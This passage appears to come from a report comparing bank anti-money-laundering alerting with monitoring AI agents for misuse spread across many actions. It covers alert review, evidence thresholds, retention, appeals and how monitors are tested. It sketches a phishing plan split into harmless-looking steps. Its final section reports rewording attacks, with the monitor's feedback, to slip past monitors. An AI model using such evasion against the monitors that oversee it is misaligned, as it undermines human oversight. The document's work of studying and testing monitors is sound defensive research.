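US institutions filed more than 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to GAO. Law enforcement agencies accessed about 9 million of them (5.4%) through FinCEN's portal. Even among the 2014 reports, which had been available the longest, agencies had accessed only 7.6% by the end of 2023.

Access is an imperfect measure of use. An investigator can download up to 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or read the main details in a list of search results without leaving a record. Some agencies also search copies of the reports on their own systems. Including those searches, GAO found that agencies accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports in fiscal year 2023.

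In GAO's survey of agencies with direct access to currency transaction reports (CTRs), an estimated 96% had used them in the previous three years, and 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. But 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, most of them with similar efficiency. Institutions filed nearly 17 million CTRs a year on average, while the tax authority's investigators opened only about 35 cases a year based on them.

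Agencies accessed 52% of the CTRs that named more than 50 parties in fiscal year 2023, compared with 2.3% of all CTRs. This does not show that the large reports were more useful, because a report with hundreds of names matches more searches. Some officials told GAO that such reports are likely to produce false matches. The combined inventory of a university's 2,000 accounts has the same weakness, since it matches almost any list of components.

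The inflation-adjusted threshold mentioned earlier would have removed at least 90% of CTRs each year. Even a smaller change, doubling the thresholds for both kinds of report, would have reduced CTRs by 65% and SARs by 21% in 2018, according to a FinCEN estimate in GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). Industry associations supported the idea because it would cut costs. Law enforcement agencies were concerned that they would lose financial intelligence and that their investigations would suffer.

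Neither estimate shows how many useful reports would disappear. If agencies accessed large and small CTRs at the same rate, removing 90% of the reports would also remove 90% of the 9 million they accessed, and the share accessed would still be 5.4%. A higher threshold improves precision only if large transactions are more often worth investigating than small ones. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that nobody has produced data showing that $10,000 is the right level for catching crime. Justifying any other level would require the same kind of data.

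A report's usefulness also depends on who files it. In fiscal year 2023, agencies accessed 9.8% of recent CTRs from money services businesses but only 2.7% of those from banks and similar institutions. Separate thresholds for different groups of filers could therefore reduce the number of reports while losing few useful ones. An AI provider could also set different thresholds for different kinds of customer, as long as attackers could not easily join the group with the most lenient one.

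Banks can already exempt some low-risk business customers from currency transaction reports (CTRs), but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely do. Exemptions take more time, cost more and carry a greater risk of breaking the rules than filing the reports. Institutions will keep filing unnecessary reports as long as filing is cheaper and safer than deciding not to file.

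The rule changes that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would alter some of these incentives. FinCEN (2026) says the current programme rules contain no standard for effectiveness, and the new ones would direct institutions towards the most useful information about the most serious threats. According to JD Supra, regulators would generally take significant action against a bank with an established programme only for significant or systemic failures. A bank that worried less about being punished for one missed case could set a higher threshold for alerts.

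### Are 90% to 95% of bank alerts false?

People who work in anti-money-laundering often say that 90% to 95% of banks' alerts are false. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post by Furst for a company that sells fraud-detection software, attributes the figure to the consulting firm PwC. A later PwC brochure gives a range of 90% to 99%. Neither figure comes with a count of alerts.

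Counts of false positives can also include alerts about actual launderers. In the monitoring process that PwC (2019) outlines, an investigator who does not consider an alert suspicious treats it as a false positive and does no further work on it, so the label records only a decision to close the alert.

Two surveys contain data. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* covers 19 large US banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about one for every 25 alerts. If each SAR came from a single alert, about 96% of alerts led to no report.

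EY (2018), another consulting firm, surveyed banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and found large differences between types of banking:

| Type of banking | Led to a SAR | Worth investigating, but no SAR | Caused by data errors | Closed after initial review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 14% | 9.1% | 1.1% | 75.7% |
| Corporate | 6% | 10% | 15% | 69% |
| Wealth management | 1% | 14% | 0.3% | 84.7% |
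| Financial markets | 0.2% | 6.2% | 9% | 84.6% |

The survey was small (its percentages fit a total of 19 respondents), so the exact figures are uncertain. The usual claim matches corporate banking, where 94% of alerts led to no SAR. It is too high for retail banking, where the figure was 86%, and too low for the other two. Some alerts that led to no SAR were still worth investigating, and calling them false makes the monitoring look worse than it was.

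The familiar figure is therefore roughly right as the share of alerts that do not lead to a report, but no data support it as the share of alerts about innocent customers. Banks rarely learn whether a customer whose alert they closed was laundering money, and a SAR records a suspicion, which may be wrong.

Banks also screen in stages, and people do much of the work. Sidley's *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020), a law firm's summary, cites a Bank Policy Institute finding that 42% of the alerts that banks turned into cases led to a SAR. At that rate, the 640,000 SARs would have come from about 1.5 million cases, so banks would have dropped roughly nine in ten alerts before opening a case. EY found that 67% of investigators worked on initial review and only 22% on more detailed investigation. As in Anthropic's design, which uses a small model as the screen,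 the first stage used most of the resources.

Cost estimates that start from the finished report miss most of the work that leads up to it. FinCEN's 2020 estimate left out running the monitoring system, reviewing alerts and turning them into cases. SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN*, a summary of a letter from financial trade groups, puts the time banks spend at 21.41 hours per SAR, compared with FinCEN's 1.98. The higher figure comes from the industry's own survey, and the industry wants fewer reports. Even so, an AI provider that budgets only for the cases it acts on would underestimate its work in the same way as FinCEN.

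Structuring is the closest banking counterpart to a decomposed plan. At the banks that recorded alerts by type, it accounted for 18% of alerts, and 3,545 structuring SARs led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. If those banks had received all 16 million alerts in the survey, about one in every 800 structuring alerts would have led to an inquiry. They probably received fewer, which would mean somewhat fewer alerts per inquiry.

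## Reviewing alerts and deciding what to do

Most alerts concern harmless people, so someone has to review each one before taking serious action against the user. A bank usually has weeks to do this, but an agent provider may have to stop an action within seconds and find out afterwards whether it was harmful.

### From alert to decision

At a bank, an analyst compares the flagged payments with the customer's history and occupation, then either closes the alert or opens a *case*, which can combine several alerts about one customer. An investigator looks at related accounts and may ask the customer what the money is for. A compliance officer or committee then decides whether to file a SAR. The bank decides separately whether to keep or close the account.

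OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar path for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag a conversation or account, and trained staff read it in context, including patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. Users can appeal its decisions.

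The best-known case to follow this path involved threats of violence, not a decomposed plan. In June 2025, OpenAI's system flagged an account that described scenarios of gun violence. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O’Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would now report such an account. After the killer's name became public, OpenAI also discovered that the same person had used a second account, so the ban had not ended their use of ChatGPT.

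After an alert, an agent provider also needs to automatically hold the agent's next action if it would be hard to undo, such as sending an email or transferring files. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that nobody can recall stolen data, so the hold should start before the first human review and last while the reviewer reads the case.

The reviewer should also record why a case was closed. US banks don't have to, and a short statement is usually enough for those that do, as Money Laundering News explains. Agent providers have more reason to keep a record, because a user's capability inventory remains full after a reviewer clears the user, and the next harmless session could trigger the same alert. The clearance should cover only the job and target that the reviewer examined, so that a thief who takes over the account can't use it for something else.

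### What a reviewer needs to see

A score of 8 out of 10 gives a reviewer nothing to check. A useful case file lists the linked actions, the component that each one supplied and the innocent explanation that the reviewer has to rule out. For a made-up user whose work concerns one hospital, it might look like this:

| Date | What the agent produced | Component | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
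| March 3 | Name and role of a payroll clerk | Target | Recruitment or sales |
| March 5 | The clerk's email address | Address | Recruitment or sales |
| March 11 | A copy of the hospital's login page | Fake page | Web design for the hospital |
| March 18 | An email about a password reset | Lure | A notice from the IT department |
| March 19 | The same email, linked to the copied page | Link | An authorised phishing test |

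Each action has an innocent explanation, but the reviewer needs one explanation that covers all of them. A recruiter wouldn't need the login page, and an IT department would link its notice to the real page. An authorised test, in which a hospital pays someone to send its staff fake phishing emails, explains all five rows.

The file should include the original text of these actions, because a language model may have marked a component wrongly. It should also show whether each request came from the user or from planted text, whether the agent refused anything, and how reviewers decided earlier alerts. Reviewers seldom need the user's unrelated sessions, so the system can withhold them unless someone gives a reason to open them.

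### A security tester and a thief with the same inventory

Suppose 19 security testers working for hospitals and one thief all have this inventory. All 20 need every component, so the inventory does not show which one is the thief.

Asking about the purpose helps only if the provider can check the answer. Many of the attackers whose logs Cisco Talos studied claimed to have permission. The provider can get better evidence by asking for a written authorisation from the hospital and confirming it using contact details it looks up independently. If 80% of testers but only 1% of thieves can supply one, about 15 testers will pass and the thief will almost certainly fail.

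Roughly four testers and one thief fail to supply proof. Some testers can't supply it because of confidentiality agreements, and others have clients who are slow to reply. Failing to supply proof therefore raises the chance that a user is the thief only from 5% to about 21%. A provider that suspended everyone without proof would suspend about four testers for every thief.

The reviewer can look for other evidence in the work itself. Code that forwards captured passwords to an outside address is more worrying than code that only counts clicks. A tester usually has agreed dates and a list of employees to test, while a thief may keep adding targets. None of these signs is conclusive, since some authorised tests collect passwords and a thief can imitate a careful tester.

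### Matching the response to the evidence

If *p* is the probability that a user is malicious, a response is worthwhile when:

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost to an innocent user

At 5%, the harm prevented has to be more than 19 times the harm done to an innocent user. At 21%, it has to be about four times as much. Holding the hospital emails for a day easily meets this standard, because the delay does a tester little harm and someone with stolen hospital passwords could do great damage. Suspending the account would harm a tester far more. It may also prevent little further harm once the emails are on hold, especially if the thief can open another account.

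A provider can therefore reserve the responses that are hardest to undo for the strongest evidence:

| Response | Cost to an innocent user | Can the provider undo it? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alert | Some loss of privacy | Yes, by deleting the record | A few components |
| Ask for the purpose | A short interruption | Yes | Several components for one target |
| Slow the agent down | Hours of delay | Yes | Several components and unusual volume |
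| Require approval | Delay, and disclosure to the approver | Mostly | A nearly full set |
| Pause the work | A missed deadline | Mostly | A full set and no verified explanation |
| Suspend the account | Lost work and income | Partly | A full set and evidence against the innocent explanation |
| Report to the police | An investigation and perhaps a charge | No | Credible evidence of serious harm, after human investigation |

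The evidence a provider needs before pausing an action also depends on what the agent is about to do. A provider can reasonably pause an email that links to a fake login page on weaker evidence than it would need to pause a web search, because victims may enter their passwords within minutes.

Each response also has limits. Asking a question warns a thief that someone is watching, which logging avoids. Slowing an agent down would hamper an attack that needs thousands of requests but would have little effect on one that needs five. Approval has to come from someone other than the user, such as their employer's security staff, and an independent tester may have no one who can give it.

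A report to the police can have consequences the provider no longer controls. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), a Florida woman faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. If a report turns out to be wrong, the provider can reopen the user's account but cannot withdraw a charge.

### Seizing the money first and asking afterwards

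US tax investigators have treated a pattern alone as enough to justify a severe response, seizing property over suspected structuring. They used *civil forfeiture*, which lets the government take property without convicting its owner of a crime. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, examined these seizures for fiscal years 2012 to 2014.

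The auditors could determine the source of the money in 278 of the sampled investigations. In 252 of them, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from crime or was involved in any illegal activity other than structuring. Most of these cases involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. Investigators established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

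Investigators relied mainly on the pattern of deposits and withdrawals, and usually interviewed the owners only after taking the money. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 investigations, but in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that anyone had considered the explanations. A judge decided only one of the 252 cases, and that owner won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

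Structuring is a crime even when the money is lawful, so these figures do not mean that 91% of the owners were innocent of it. TIGTA found many of the patterns compelling. Quick seizures also left investigators little reason to look for an underlying crime, so some may have gone unnoticed. But the seizure programme's stated purpose was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and only 47 of the 278 cases, or 17%, involved an established tax violation or other illegal activity.

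The agencies involved also had a financial interest in seizures. Of the $57.5 million forfeited in civil structuring cases in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, $25.3 million went to other federal, state and local agencies. An AI provider does not profit in this way from suspending a user, but it may prefer a wrongful suspension, which few people hear about, to an attack that makes the news.

In October 2014 the IRS stopped pursuing money from legal sources in structuring cases except in exceptional circumstances, and the Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015. Investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year. In April 2017, members of Congress reintroduced a bill to limit these seizures (Money Laundering News, 2017). Under the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, the IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal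 source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime.

Returning the money took years. Starting in June 2016, the IRS sent about 1,861 letters inviting owners to ask for it back, and it had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit. A provider can avoid the same mistake by asking for an explanation before suspending an account and requiring the reviewer to write down why the explanation is inadequate.

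### How too many reports hide the important ones

A provider's decisions will also depend on what regulators punish. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled this for banks. In the model, a bank monitors a transaction, receives an imperfect signal of whether it is laundering, and decides whether to report it. The bank cannot tell the government how strong the signal was. The government decides how thoroughly to investigate, and fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report. It does not fine false reports.

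A made-up example shows the effect. Of 10,000 transactions, 100 are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time:

| Signal | Laundering | Lawful | Share that is laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Not suspicious | 10 | 8,910 | 0.11% |

Suppose a report costs the bank $50, the government eventually proves half of all unreported laundering, and the fine is $50,000. Not reporting an unsuspicious transaction costs the bank $28 on average, which is less than the cost of a report, so the bank doesn't report it. Not reporting a suspicious one costs about $2,080, so the bank reports it. The government receives 1,080 reports, and one in 12 concerns laundering.

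With a fine of $1 million, not reporting a transaction costs the bank about $560 on average, even if the transaction isn't suspicious, so the bank now reports all 10,000. It misses no laundering, but because only 1% of its reports concern laundering, the same share as among all transactions, the government learns no more than it would without any reports.

Takáts suggests lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $600 fee would make it cheaper for the bank not to report unsuspicious transactions, even with the $1 million fine, but the bank would still report suspicious ones. Fines must stay high enough to give banks a reason to monitor transactions.

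The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more serious harm more thoroughly, so it is more likely to discover a case the bank missed, and the bank's expected penalty rises even if the fine stays the same.

US data up to 2006 fit the model. Fines and reports both rose while prosecutions for laundering fell, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. Other changes could have caused the fall in prosecutions, so the data offer only modest support for the model. According to MoFo's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a Treasury official has since called it inefficient and unnecessary to spend effort reporting structuring data about legitimate businesses.

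### What this implies for rules on AI providers

Suppose a law fined AI providers for every attack they failed to report but had no penalty for false reports. In the earlier example of a service with one million users, Magnet flagged 75 attackers and about 35,700 harmless users. Under such a law, the provider would be safest reporting all of them, and the police would have to investigate about 477 people for every attacker they found.

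US law already requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI filed 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. This duty is a poor model for reporting decomposed plans. An image can be illegal in itself, so a reviewer can often identify a violation by looking at it, whereas a copied login page and a password email are both legal on their own.

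Reports that rest on judgement are far rarer. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in that quarter and plans to publish regular reports on such referrals from early 2027. OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. Outsiders would need to know how many cases its staff reviewed and what the police found to judge whether 200 is too many or too few.

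A direct fee could discourage a provider from reporting an urgent threat to someone's life. Requiring a human investigation and written reasons would also discourage unnecessary reports, because each report would take staff time. It would address the model's other problem too, which is that a report is only a yes or a no. If a report lists the linked actions and the explanations a reviewer ruled out, the police can see how strong the evidence is.

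### The argument for strict enforcement

Weak enforcement also harms people. A bank pays for its monitoring but does not suffer most of the harm from laundering, so it will do too little if nobody checks. The same is true of an AI provider, which may also lose a paying customer whenever it suspends an account.

Evidence from Italy suggests that inspections can improve banks' reporting. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks after on-site inspections with changes at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some action. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, so at least some of these banks had been reporting too little.

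This is consistent with Takáts, whose model also requires some pressure. An inspection differs from a heavy fine for a single missed case because inspectors can examine how a bank reaches its decisions. Regulators of AI providers could do the same by sampling closed cases and checking whether the reviewers' reasons hold up. A provider would then gain nothing by reporting everyone, and regulators could detect a careless reviewer who files few reports.

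Strict laws against structuring also have a practical defence, because launderers hide where their money comes from and a law that applied only to proven criminal proceeds would often fail to catch them. In Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, the head of the IRS's criminal investigators defended the seizures by saying that the law does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources. That is correct, but it is a stronger reason to investigate a pattern than to seize the money before anyone asks about it.

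### Who keeps the records and who reads them

A provider cannot link a user's actions over time without storing them. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic's default policy has been to keep the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, including for organisations whose data it had previously agreed not to keep. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. As a temporary exception, eligible customers can use some of these models without retention until Anthropic has a monitoring system that lets them store the records themselves, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can in some cases, such as when an automated system flags the content, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot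 alter.

If a classifier flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. For a decomposed plan, Anthropic may therefore keep the one session that looked suspicious but delete the harmless-looking sessions around it after 30 days. Those deleted sessions may contain the plan's other components, or evidence that would clear a security tester.

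Human review is intrusive even when the reviewer follows every rule. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a former reviewer who felt she was reading people's diaries for a living, and a team too small to keep up with the disturbing messages it received. If the threshold for alerts were lowered, staff would read more innocent people's conversations and take longer to reach the dangerous ones.

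Both companies have developed ways for some business customers to keep their content private from the provider's staff:

- Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store the records in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software looks for patterns over a rolling window and sends its alerts to the customer, whose own staff review them. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases, starting in autumn 2026.
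- OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal.

Customers' staff are well placed to recognise an authorised phishing test or a stolen password. But sending alerts to them works badly if the customer itself is malicious, because the alert then goes to the attacker. OpenAI can still act on the alert's category and severity, though it has little evidence for distinguishing an authorised test from a real attack.

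For severe risks, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw these privacy terms for particular customers and models after notifying the customer in writing. Its staff may then read flagged content. The advance notice is fair to an innocent company, but it also gives time for a guilty one to move its work elsewhere.

### Secrecy and the right to appeal

US law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a SAR about them. A launderer who knew about the report could move the money or destroy records. But innocent customers can't correct a report they don't know about. A bank may also close the account, whether or not it has filed a report, and staff who fear revealing a SAR may give no useful reason. The customer then has to find another bank without knowing what to explain to it.

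AI providers have no general duty to keep the suspensions they impose secret, and users in the European Union have a right to challenge some of them. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes an internal complaints process, optional out-of-court dispute settlement, and warnings that OpenAI sometimes gives users before taking further action.

An appeal is of little use if the user doesn't know what the provider suspects. The security tester could reply with the hospital's authorisation if told that the activity looked like phishing against that hospital, but could offer only a general denial if told just that the account broke the rules. Thieves would learn little from the fuller explanation because they already know what they have been doing. The provider can withhold how many components trigger an alert and how it linked the accounts. If it has also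 reported the user to the police, it can delay mentioning the report while disclosure would endanger someone or harm the investigation.

Appeals reveal only some of a provider's mistakes, so they do not measure its error rate. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans (about 3% of appeals and 0.1% of bans), according to figures quoted in *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*. Many of the other bans may have been correct, but some innocent users probably gave up or opened a new account instead of appealing, just as many owners of seized money gave up without going to court. A provider could better estimate its error rate by having a second reviewer examine a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

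## Testing whether the monitor works

A provider can review a sample of bans to estimate how many innocent users it has banned, but not how many attackers its monitor never flagged. It needs several tests to measure both. Tests on recorded traces should come first, because a badly chosen threshold or a wrong label will distort every later result.

### Fixing the threshold before scoring

If testers try every threshold on a set of traces and report the best result, the monitor will look better than it is. They should instead divide the harmless traces into two parts, choose the threshold on one, and measure the monitor on the other without changing anything.

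This is why the main timing results of *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* are optimistic. To measure the effect, the researchers repeated the calculation 500 times, each time setting the threshold on a random tenth of the harmless traces and scoring the monitors on the rest. Average recall barely changed, but the share of first alerts inside the harm window fell by about 12 percentage points on average, with both Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. A stricter threshold can delay an early first alert until it falls inside the window, so testers who are free to choose the threshold can usually find one that makes the timing look better. With Gemma 4, the correction lowered the action monitor's share from 43% to 26%, which moved it from above to below the single-message monitor, whose share stayed at 33%.

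The set of harmless traces used to choose the threshold also has to be large enough to estimate the false positive rate reliably. The benchmark used 58, and a threshold that flags 10% of them could easily flag anywhere from 4% to 19% of later harmless traces. In the benchmark's split, the 10% target produced false positive rates between 1.3% and 13%. At 1.3%, extract-and-evaluate on Qwen3.6 caught only 54% of decomposed plans, compared with 86% at the best threshold that kept false positives within 10%. Testers should therefore report both the target and measured false positive rates.

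Harmless use also changes over time, for instance when an agent gains a new tool, so a threshold set in March needs to be checked again on June's traffic. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, lists testing on data from a different period as well as on data outside the original sample.

A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. In one of the benchmark's configurations, Qwen3.6 used up its output allowance on reasoning before giving a score. The software recorded each missing score as harmless, and the AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, no better than chance. Testers can detect this failure without labelled attacks by counting how many different scores the monitor gives, which in this case fell from 303 to 10.

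### Checking the labels

Recall and timing measurements are only as reliable as the labels behind them. In the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 labelled the message at which each decomposed plan first became harmful. A second copy of the same model labelled the same message in 37 of 40 traces, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, matched in only 27. The two companies' models mostly differed on whether an action was harmful at all, rather than on when it happened. No human labelled these traces, so the comparison measures consistency between models, not accuracy.

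The labels also changed when the researchers revised their method. Of 548 traces with an earlier label, 212 kept the same starting point, 294 got a different one, and 42 were found to have no clearly harmful action. The typical shift was three messages later, which is large compared with the median harm window of 10 messages. Small differences in timing between monitors may therefore reflect the labels.

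High agreement can also be misleading. To check that their subtasks looked harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues compared human labels with Llama Guard's on 150 of them, and the two agreed on 94.67%. But Llama Guard labelled about 97% of all subtasks harmless. If the human labelled the same share harmless, the two would agree about 95% of the time even if both assigned labels at random in those proportions. A check with equal numbers of subtasks that Llama Guard labelled harmful and harmless would be more informative.

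Wrong labels distort the measured false positive rate most when false alarms are rare. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000. If a tester runs it on 30,000 real users labeled harmless, it should raise about three false alarms. But if three of those users are attackers and the monitor catches them, the tester will count about six, doubling the measured rate. Testers should check every flag in the harmless set by hand, which is feasible because there are so few.

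### Measuring false alarms on similar work

Testing the monitor on ordinary chats understates how often it will raise false alarms. These chats contain no tool calls, so nobody in them sends an email or publishes a web page. They also include few people whose jobs involve actions that could be steps in an attack, such as security testers, web developers and people who send bulk email.

In a made-up example, 1% of a service's users do such work. The monitor flags 20% of them and 0.01% of everyone else. Among one million harmless users, it raises about 2,000 false alerts on the first group and 99 on the second. The overall false-alert rate is 0.21%, about 21 times the 0.01% that a test on ordinary chat alone would give.

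A better test samples each of these occupations separately and weights each result by that occupation's share of real use. Testers should also report each group's rate separately. They should choose users by something other than the monitor's score, such as customer type. The provider's own security and web teams are a convenient place to start because they can explain what they were doing.

The number of harmless cases needed depends on the rate the tester wants to establish. If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarm in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5%:

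n = log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, *n* is about 30,000. Every false alarm in the test raises the number needed:

| False alarms seen | Harmless cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

A test with only 30,000 cases would fail many good monitors. A monitor whose true false-alarm rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a false alarm. Testers should plan for a larger sample and fix its size in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the monitor appear better than it is.

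The cases must also be independent. Thirty thousand traces from 300 users provide much less evidence than the formula assumes, because each user repeats similar work. If a monitor adds up each user's activity over 90 days, each case is one user's full 90 days, so the test needs 30,000 users. Few services have that many security testers. If a provider tests 300 of them and gets no false alarms, it can conclude only that the false alarm rate for security testers is probably below 1%.

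### Looking below the alarm level

Tests on harmless work cannot show how many attacks a monitor misses. Banks look for missed cases with *below-the-line testing*, in which analysts review activity just under the alert threshold as though it had raised an alert. If the threshold is $9,000 in cash deposits a week, analysts might review a sample of customers who deposited between $8,000 and $9,000. If many of these cases deserve a SAR, the threshold is too high. In *above-the-line testing*, analysts review alerts just over the threshold. If almost none are useful, the bank may be able to raise the threshold.

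The Federal Reserve's guidance names neither method but covers the general idea under "outcomes analysis", which means comparing a model's output with what really happened. The guidance replaced the main 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, but it is not enforceable. It excludes simple fixed rules, such as adding up a day's cash, as well as generative and agentic AI. Supervisors plan to ask for information on how banks use such AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. For now, a provider of AI agents can borrow the guidance's methods, but the guidance sets no standard for a language-model monitor.

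In the earlier example of one million traces, 100 of them harmful, the monitor caught 70 plans with the threshold at 8. Another 9,015 traces scored 7, and 15 of those were harmful. If staff review 600 of the 9,015 at random, they should find about one harmful trace, and multiplying by 15 gives the correct estimate of 15 missed plans. But they have a 37% chance of finding none, and finding one would be consistent with as many as 84 missed plans. Reviewing all 9,015 would remove this sampling uncertainty but take about eight times as much work as reviewing the ordinary alerts.

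Below-the-line testing is much weaker for scores further below the threshold. About 900,000 traces scored below 6, and six of them were harmful. If staff review 600 of the 900,000 and find nothing, they can rule out only a total higher than about 4,500 missed plans. The method can therefore help a provider decide whether to lower the threshold slightly, but it can't establish how many harmful plans the monitor misses in total.

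Reviewers should receive these cases mixed with real alerts, since they may dismiss a case too quickly if they know it scored low. Each case should also include the same linked history that an alert would.

### Planting known cases

Staff can measure recall more directly by running known decomposed plans through the live service from test accounts. This also tests the logs, the links between sessions and the people who review alerts. The targets should be fictional organisations whose websites and email addresses the testers control, so that nobody is harmed. A few people outside the review team need a list of the planted cases so they can stop anyone from reporting them to the police.

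For each planted attack, testers should plant a legitimate job with the same steps, such as an authorised phishing test. Otherwise, reviewers who confirmed every alert would get a perfect score. The test accounts also need some ordinary history, because a new account that does nothing but carry out a plan may be unusually easy to detect.

Testers should record where each plan escapes. In a made-up test of 50 plans, the results might be:

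| Stage | Plans remaining |
|---|---|
| The logs contain every step | 46 |
| The monitor links the steps | 38 |
| The monitor raises an alert | 30 |
| A reviewer confirms the alert | 27 |
| The provider stops the agent in time | 18 |

The monitor raised an alert on 30 of the 38 plans whose steps it had linked (79%), but the provider stopped only 36% of all 50 plans. A better language model would not help stop the 12 plans that escaped before it had the full evidence, or the nine that reviewers confirmed too late. With only 50 plans tested, the true share stopped could be from about 23% to 51%.

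Planted cases measure recall only on the kinds of attack that testers think of. Running them once through each way of using the service is still worthwhile, because it can expose activity that the monitor never receives.

### What TD Bank did not monitor

TD Bank, the tenth-largest US bank, had such a gap for years. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to fail to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme, and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion (IRS, *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, 2024; copy of the Justice Department's announcement).

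The bank's automated monitoring excluded domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House (the network that carries payments such as wages), most checks and many other kinds of transaction. As a result, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024, according to Justice Department figures reported by Westfair Online. Bradley's *$3B TD Bank AML Settlement Is A Wake-Up Call For All Banks* (2024) explains that the bank had judged the domestic transfers low risk. The bank also added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 to late 2022, while new ways to pay, such as Zelle and Venmo, made those transfers riskier.

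If laundering was spread evenly across this volume and the monitoring caught 90% of what it covered, overall recall would have been about 7%. A test using only monitored transactions would still have shown 90% recall.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) gives an example of what TD Bank missed. From 2018 to 2023, the bank processed more than 3,000 transactions, worth over $300 million, for a fraudulent investment scheme. It began filing suspicious activity reports only after law enforcement inquired in 2021, and those reports covered about 1% of the suspicious activity. In 2024 it reported about 98% of the transactions. Nearly half had involved checks, which it did not monitor. The bank admitted only the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.

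Better testing alone might not have fixed this. FinCEN found that the bank's independent testing missed important gaps, but also that the officer in charge of compliance knew of monitoring gaps that lasted for years. That officer and a more senior manager had at times listed keeping the programme's costs flat as an accomplishment. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) therefore required an outside consultant to review the whole programme and send the findings directly to the regulator as well as the board.

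A provider of AI agents could leave similar gaps by exempting actions it considers low risk, customers whose data it does not keep, or helper agents whose work it does not log. The provider can look for these gaps by comparing the number of actions the monitor scored with a separate count, such as one from billing records, for each tool and type of customer. A large difference means some activity never reached the monitor.

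### Attacks that the tests leave out

A monitor that covers everything and passes these tests may still fail against an attacker who learns from each alert. In a limited test of this, the benchmark's researchers had Gemma 4 reword the agent's messages in 40 decomposed plans that a monitor had caught. Gemma 4 had up to five attempts per plan and received the monitor's reasons as feedback. At most one plan escaped the action monitor, and two escaped the sequential monitor.

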